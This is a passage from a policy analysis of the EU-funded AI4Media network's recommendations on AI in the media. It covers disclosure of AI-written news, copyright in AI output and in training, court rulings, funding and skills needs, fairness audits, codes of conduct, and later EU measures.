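Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, tested whether these rules match what readers want. Their experiment involved 227 of the 1,448 people in a Dutch survey. Each saw a headline about either a private donation to the national museum or rising immigration, with a label attributing the article to a human journalist or to AI. They rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

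In total, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news without their knowing, and 21.5% disagreed. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to whether people would share, pay for or report the article. But only about 57 people read each version of the headline, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Piasecki and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated.

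The evidence that readers want more control is weaker. About 38% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation. Only 29.9% wanted more information about how the news was produced and distributed, while 45.4% did not. Piasecki and colleagues take 3 as the midpoint of the scale, and describe average scores of 3.85 for filtering news by source and 3.90 for reporting an article as moderately high agreement. The midpoint is 4, so on average people leaned slightly against both.

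They conclude that the exception for edited text goes against readers' interests, and that publishers should disclose AI authorship unless a journalist has substantially transformed the text. The survey doesn't quite show this, because its question contrasted AI with a human journalist and didn't mention an editor. Some readers who object to an unchecked AI article might accept one that an editor had verified.

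### Copyright in what AI produces

AI4Media set out its position on copyright in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Krack and colleagues argued that copyright exists to encourage people to create and share expression while leaving the public enough freedom to build on it. An AI system has no intentions or emotions to express, so protecting its output would not serve that purpose, and leaving the output free for everyone to use would give people more material for new works. They concluded that the EU should not treat AI systems as authors, protect AI-generated works by copyright or create a special new right for those works.

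The argument is weakest on incentives, because the people who pay for software might need encouragement even if the software doesn't. Krack and colleagues raise this question at the start but never really answer it. They also present the World Intellectual Property Organization as agreeing with them, although the passage they quote only compares refusing protection, which would favour "the dignity of human creativity", with granting it, which would favour the largest supply of works for consumers.

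Their conclusion nevertheless fits EU law well. Under the Court of Justice's case law, copyright protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices. In 2023 a Prague court refused to protect an image that DALL-E had generated from a user's prompt. Works that combine human and AI contributions are harder to judge, but a journalist who rewrites an AI draft can have copyright in her creative contribution.

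The test for copyright differs from the test for labelling. A careful fact-check may exempt an AI-written article from labelling without adding anything creative. The newspaper could then publish the article unlabelled, as its own, but have no copyright to enforce if a competitor copied the text.

### Copying works to train AI

AI4Media argues that the copies made to train an AI model are "non-expressive" and should therefore not infringe copyright. Copyright includes the exclusive right to make copies, and training requires a huge number of them. But that right exists because people appreciate the expression in a work, and nobody reads or enjoys a copy that only a training program processes. Krack and colleagues add that having to ask permission for every work would discourage developers or push them towards poor-quality data.

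The third step comes from Matthew Sag, an American scholar writing about US law. American courts can excuse copying under the flexible doctrine of fair use, whereas EU law has a broad reproduction right and a closed list of exceptions. The right covers direct or indirect, temporary or permanent copies "by any means and in any form", whether or not anyone reads them. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a media-monitoring company could infringe copyright by automatically storing and printing eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles.

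The EU's 2019 copyright directive already contained two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. AI4Media's copyright section mentions neither exception.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
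| Access required | Lawful access | Lawful access |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | No | Yes, by machine-readable means for content online |

If non-expressive copying were outside copyright, these exceptions would have little purpose. Article 3 already gives university laboratories much of what AI4Media wanted for them. AI4Media's recommendation would also have given commercial developers the same freedom and removed the opt-out. This position is surprising because the network's members included broadcasters with valuable archives.

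The AI Act builds on the opt-out by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. A recital applies the policy requirement to models trained outside the EU, though it is debatable how far a recital can extend copyright law beyond the EU's borders.

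Publishers and creators consider the opt-out and the training-data summary inadequate. An opt-out doesn't remove a work from a model that has already been trained on it, and a photographer can't add one to every website that hosts a copy of her picture. The summary describes sources in general terms, so an author may be unable to tell whether a developer used a particular book. Many also object to the text and data mining exception, because legislators wrote it before chatbots could produce texts that compete with the originals.

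That objection shows the main problem with AI4Media's third step. People read the output even if nobody reads the training copies, and the output may contain protected expression or replace a visit to the publisher's website. The practical point about permission is stronger, but it doesn't mean that use must be free. Large publishers have sold licences to AI developers since 2023, and collecting societies could license the work of many smaller rightsholders at once.

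By June 2024 the discussion within AI4Media had shifted from the worry, raised in 2022, that copyright would hold developers back to concern for the organisations whose content developers were taking. At AI4Media's final policy event, media practitioners raised copyrighted training data as a continuing problem, and Rasa Bocyte of the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision introduced an AI4Media initiative on how the media were responding to crawling, the automated collection of web content. *It is time to enforce AI regulation* (AI4Media, 2024) reports that participants agreed EU legislation had yet to capture the full extent of the problem.

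### Court rulings and proposals since 2024

German courts have reached different results on different facts. LAION, a non-profit organisation that compiles datasets for AI training, downloaded a photograph to check whether it matched its description. A Hamburg court allowed this under the research exception in September 2024, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. The case concerned building a dataset, not training a model on it.

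In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, because users could retrieve them, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover such copies. OpenAI could still appeal, but the reasoning directly challenges AI4Media's idea of non-expressive copying, because a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics has retained the song's expression.

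The issue reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued after Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked whether training such a chatbot involves reproduction and, if so, whether the Article 4 exception covers it. It also asked whether showing users text that partly matches a press article communicates that text to the public, and whether the provider is responsible for copies that appear in response to a user's prompt. AI4Media's argument depends on a favourable answer about training, but that answer alone wouldn't settle the questions about output.

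EU institutions have mostly tried to make the opt-out work better. A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits signatories to following robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which other machine-readable opt-outs developers should recognise.

In a non-binding resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for fuller disclosure of the protected works used to train AI and fair payment for rightsholders. It also said that copyright should not protect content generated entirely by AI, a position AI4Media had recommended in 2022.

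## What AI4Media asked EU policymakers to do

In their 2022 pilot recommendations, Krack and colleagues mainly asked the EU to pay for training, publish practical guidance, open up data and computing power, and make AI suppliers explain their products. Most of the recommendations had little to do with the wording of particular laws. Krack and colleagues listed dozens of requests without estimating their cost or saying which mattered most.

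### Media companies: skills, legal guidance and bargaining power

A broadcaster's innovation team often has a small budget and no one to consult about AI ethics. The broadcaster may have AI guidelines, but Krack and colleagues say these tend to describe principles and are hard for a small team to apply. Media organisations also could not afford to compete with large companies for AI specialists.

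AI4Media proposed EU training programmes for media professionals, and secondments between newsrooms and research labs. It suggested the International AI Doctoral Academy, which it had helped to set up, as one of the bodies for the training. It also wanted a guide to the laws that apply to each kind of media organisation, and standard templates for common data protection problems, modelled on Creative Commons licences. It asked for clarity on datasets that are free for research but not for commercial use, because innovation teams needed to know when a prototype built on such data became a product that required a paid licence.

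Small organisations also have little influence over what they buy. Suppliers design AI tools to sell to many customers, so they have little reason to change one for a local newspaper. Krack and colleagues cite the media scholar Felix Simon, who found that news organisations become dependent on the large technology companies that provide AI services and infrastructure. Participants at a later AI4Media workshop said that only some media organisations could get their recommender systems adjusted, for example to optimise for something other than clicks.

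Krack and colleagues proposed that media organisations act together. The EU would fund networks through which they could share their needs and make joint demands, and a "media data space" would help them pool resources. Krack and colleagues recognised that broadcasters see each other as competitors and that rules against collusion discourage cooperation. But they didn't explain how much joint action would be lawful, which a publisher would need to know before negotiating alongside its rivals. Joint purchasing is often legally safe for small buyers. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, it is unlikely to create market power if the buyers' combined share is at most 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

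Krack and colleagues feared that the AI Act would make this dependence worse. The draft put most duties on developers, so smaller newsrooms might be unable to afford to build their own tools and have to buy them from technology companies. The adopted Act probably has less effect than they feared, because few newsroom tools are high-risk. A newspaper that builds its own headline generator has few duties under the Act, and a lack of money and engineers is more likely to stop it.

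The draft also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. Krack and colleagues thought sandboxes suited products almost ready for sale and might not suit early newsroom experiments. The 2024 text addresses part of this problem more simply by exempting research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying an experimental news feed on readers.

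### Researchers: data and computing power

AI researchers need large amounts of realistic data, but media companies make money from their archives and are reluctant to share them. Researchers who collect data themselves take a legal risk. In January 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab for breaches of the GDPR that included publishing raw data from Twitter accounts. It also fined one of the group's researchers €1,200.

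Krack and colleagues asked the EU to support public datasets that comply with the GDPR and standard agreements for sharing data between media companies and laboratories. They also wanted funding to "clear" older datasets by getting consent from the people in them, so that researchers could use the data to develop deepfake detectors. Getting consent seems impractical for large collections of online images, because the people in them may be unidentified. Consent is also only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, so guidance on the others might have helped more.

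People who make fakes can use each new generation of software immediately, whereas researchers may wait years for a suitable EU grant programme. Krack and colleagues therefore argued for steady funding and suggested frequent calls for smaller, shorter projects. They also asked for access to large computing facilities, because European researchers were competing with much richer laboratories in the United States, Canada and China.

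They also asked for a "safe regulatory space" with clear limits on ethical AI research. They didn't specify whether researchers working within those limits would be exempt from any law or just get better advice.

### The public: bias audits and fairness certificates

Krack and colleagues' proposals on bias would mainly benefit the public. Language models learn largely from text produced in rich countries and in widely used languages, so they may represent minorities badly. The paper also cites research on hate speech detectors that censored the groups they were supposed to protect.

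AI4Media proposed that AI systems come with fairness audit reports and certificates. Independent authorities at EU level could carry out the audits, and suppliers would publish information about their training data.

Deciding what a certificate should certify is difficult. Suppose a newspaper's moderation tool catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones, whoever writes them. Two groups of readers each post 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive in the first group and 20 in the second. The tool removes 135 comments from the first group, 45 of them harmless (33%), and 67 from the second, 49 of them harmless (73%). Its error rates are the same for both groups, but the second group can reasonably complain that most of its removed comments were harmless.

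A certificate would therefore have to specify the fairness measure, task and language the auditor used. Krack and colleagues recognised that some bias is unavoidable, but they didn't propose a standard. A published audit with error rates would be more useful to a newspaper than a pass mark, and harder for a supplier to use as advertising.

### Why AI4Media advised against a general code of conduct

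AI4Media first considered a European Digital Media Code of Conduct to deal with some of these problems. Krack and colleagues looked at existing codes in journalism, broadcasting and video games before deciding against it.

AI4Media found no code on AI that covered all the media, but several organisations had written or were drafting their own. The BBC had six principles for machine learning and a checklist for its technical teams. Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, had ten guidelines, which became fully binding only when a product was nearly ready for release. Press councils in Britain, Flanders and Catalonia were working on AI rules or had recently published some. All three sets of rules covered transparency, but only the British draft included a right to complain about AI-generated content. French-speaking Belgium's press council thought its existing code was enough.

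These codes already overlapped, and most drew on the same general principles as the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Krack and colleagues concluded that another broad list would not help people apply the principles. They also objected that "media" had no agreed definition, so it was unclear who would have to follow the code. They added that ethical risks differ between a news agency and a public broadcaster, and between finding stories, recommending them and moderating comments.

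The study also cites AI4Media's survey, in which 13% of both researchers and media professionals, or about 20 of the 150 respondents, followed or belonged to a code on AI ethics. This is weak evidence for or against a new code, because low use might mean that the sector needs a better code or that people would ignore a new one. A separate survey of European journalists and press council members, by Ramon Llull University in Barcelona, supports the second explanation a little more. Young journalists were the most likely to know that ethics codes existed but knew the least about their rules.

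Krack and colleagues proposed alternatives to a code: practical guidance with real examples for each use of AI, an online observatory to collect resources, and possibly a certification scheme. This seems right, because a games studio and a news agency would probably have learned little from a code broad enough to cover both.

However, the same report asks the EU to "consider an instrument focusing specifically on the use of AI in the media". Such an instrument would have faced the same objections about definitions and differing needs, and the report doesn't explain how it would avoid them. AI4Media may have had guidance in mind, although the survey's respondents mostly wanted clear regulation on the main problems. The European Media Freedom Act has since defined media services, which weakens one of the objections. In late 2023 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, published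 guidelines on AI in journalism that include help with choosing suppliers. They are closer to the practical guidance AI4Media wanted than to a general code.

### From three workshops to six policy needs

AI4Media tested its recommendations at three policy workshops in 2023, and each group wanted something different. The media professionals at the first workshop emphasised long-term funding. *AI4Media Results in Brief*, by Schjøtt Hansen, Dutkiewicz and Krack, reports that the Pisa workshop drew 30 to 40 consortium members, many of them technical experts, whose requests included open-source models, access to data and a requirement that large AI models be carbon neutral.

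The third workshop brought together about 10 researchers in Amsterdam. Krack and Schjøtt Hansen write in a separate report, also titled *AI4Media Results in Brief*, that the researchers wanted stronger competition policy, protection against addictive design and more public participation in decisions about technology. The researchers also asked for protection of copyrighted works used in training, although the 2022 recommendations had favoured free use.

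All three groups agreed that people should know when the media use AI but disagreed about how much to disclose. Participants in Pisa worried that labels on everything would become like cookie notices, which people click away without reading. Some suggested disclosing only uses with a large effect on the public.

In the 2023 white paper, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues sometimes make the groups sound more united than they were. They write that everyone agreed research would continue to need money from big technology companies. Yet the reports from Pisa and Amsterdam both describe mixed reactions to the statement that research should never rely on such money, and some people in Pisa fully agreed with it. They also write that the Amsterdam researchers agreed that these companies want strict regulation to eliminate small competitors, but the workshop report describes a split.

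The white paper's six policy needs combine these discussions with AI4Media's workshops for industry:

- **Transparency.** Suppliers should reveal enough for a media organisation to judge a tool and explain it to the public. Engineers and journalists within the same organisation also need to understand each other better.
- **Research.** Researchers and civil society groups should have access to AI suppliers' data and systems. Some participants warned that access alone might reveal little about how a model works.
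- **Responsible development.** Organisations need training and long-term funding to build tools that last beyond a short project.
- **AI divides.** Small organisations and speakers of less common languages need affordable tools.
- **Power imbalances.** Public computing facilities and language models should offer an alternative to big technology companies, and buyers should have more say over their data and how a model works.
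- **Effects on society.** Policy should consider job losses, environmental damage and copyright as well as harm to individuals.

Some practical evidence supports the need concerning smaller languages. At the workshop on content moderation, two participants described adapting a model to a similar language with only 10–20% of the labelled data and getting high accuracy. Neighbouring countries could therefore share much of the cost of a moderation tool. The white paper gives no details of the tests, and the method may work less well for languages with no close relatives.

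Staff from audiovisual archives made the request for bargaining power more concrete by discussing what they would demand from an AI supplier. They wanted to keep ownership of their data, store it locally, be able to replace parts of a system later, and have a remedy if the system didn't work. A group of archives could put these terms in a shared contract without waiting for a new law.

### Enforcing existing laws first

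By the Brussels event of June 2024, the laws that AI4Media had analysed as drafts were ready to enforce or close to it. AI4Media reports that the final panel wanted fewer new AI laws for a while, so that regulators and media organisations could implement the existing ones and learn from them. The panellists were Peggy Valcke of the Belgian telecoms regulator and KU Leuven, Renate Schroeder of the European Federation of Journalists, Júlia Tar of the news site Euractiv and Tomás Dodds of Leiden University. Media practitioners also welcomed a pause. Representatives of three Belgian media regulators said they would need enough staff and specialist expertise.

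This advice is compatible with the 2022 call to consider a media-specific instrument, because that call set no deadline. The timing also makes sense, since a newspaper still working out its duties under the AI Act would gain little from another law with slightly different definitions.

Enforcement can only help where a law already contains a suitable duty. The Digital Services Act can require a platform to assess its recommender system, but it doesn't require an AI company to negotiate with a local newspaper. In its account of the event, AI4Media acknowledges that the new laws did little about the imbalance between technology companies and the media, or about funding and job losses. Participants therefore wanted the EU to revisit these laws after a few years. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act only 17 months after the event, before the high-risk rules had applied, so it could not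 have learned much from enforcing them.

AI4Media planned to send its final recommendations to the Commission soon after the event. No public copy seems to be available, and it is unclear whether AI4Media ever published them. People outside the network and the Commission therefore cannot easily check whether the final recommendations still include the call for a media-specific instrument.

### What the EU has done since

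The EU has acted on several of the same problems, mostly through funding and laws that apply to every industry.

| Request | Closest EU measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared media data space | An EU-funded project, TEMS, began building one in 2023 | Publishers still decide what to share |
| Access to computing power | By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories" linked to public supercomputers | Media organisations compete with other industries for access |
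| Models for smaller languages | OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project to build open language models, began in February 2025 | Its budget is small compared with those of leading AI companies |
| Fairness audits | The AI Act requires bias checks for high-risk systems; the DSA requires independent audits of very large platforms | Most newsroom tools fall outside both |
| Practical legal guidance | The Commission has published guidelines on several parts of the AI Act | They follow the Act's articles, not the work of a newsroom |
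| Fairer contracts | The Data Act has restricted unfair data terms imposed on business customers since September 2025 | The restriction doesn't cover the price |

Transparency from suppliers has improved unevenly. If a newspaper builds an archive search tool on a general-purpose model, the AI Act requires the model's provider to give the newspaper information about the model's capabilities and limitations. If the newspaper buys a finished headline generator, that information goes to the company that made the tool, which the Act doesn't require to pass it on because the tool isn't high-risk. Smaller newsrooms, which have the least expertise, are more likely to buy finished tools, so they may also get the least information.

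More computing power doesn't remove the dependence on technology companies. A broadcaster could train a model on a public supercomputer and still need a commercial cloud service to run it every day. It would also need engineers to maintain it, and Krack and colleagues described a shortage of such skills in 2022. Shared tools, with a permanent team to look after them, would help small organisations more than a one-off grant to each.

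Competition law might also help publishers as suppliers of content. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for its AI services without paying them fairly or letting them refuse while keeping their search traffic. The case won't necessarily help publishers as buyers of AI tools.

### Whether EU bodies used the advice

AI4Media tried to reach policymakers. In *Final report on dissemination and communication activities*, Bravo and Carola (2024) list them among AI4Media's target audiences and describe factsheets and booklets that summarised the network's longer reports. They highlight website traffic, social media growth and engagement as signs of success, but these measure attention and don't show whether an official changed a policy. *The AI4Media Strategic Research Agenda on AI for the Media Industry*, an article on the Commission's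 Futurium website, predicts that the recommendations will help policymakers draft laws, but this doesn't show that policymakers used them.

CORDIS mentions the policy recommendations in its summary of the project's results but doesn't report that any EU body used them. AI4Media's own list of its effects on society, which appears with *New Use Cases Demo Videos Now Live!*, includes a museum exhibition and software that helps journalists detect AI-generated images, but no change in EU policy.

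Similarities between the requests and later EU measures are weak evidence of AI4Media's influence, because the EU had often begun work on those measures before AI4Media asked for them. The Commission planned a media data space in December 2020. Its original DSA proposal already included data access for researchers, and its original AI Act proposal included regulatory sandboxes.

Better evidence of influence would be a parliamentary amendment that credited AI4Media, a citation in a Commission impact assessment, or an official's account of using the advice. The network's summaries include no such evidence, but that doesn't rule out influence. Policymakers took part in the 2022 consultation, and the Commission received the reports because it funded the project. The consultation followed the Chatham House Rule, so an official could have picked up an idea there without leaving any public record.
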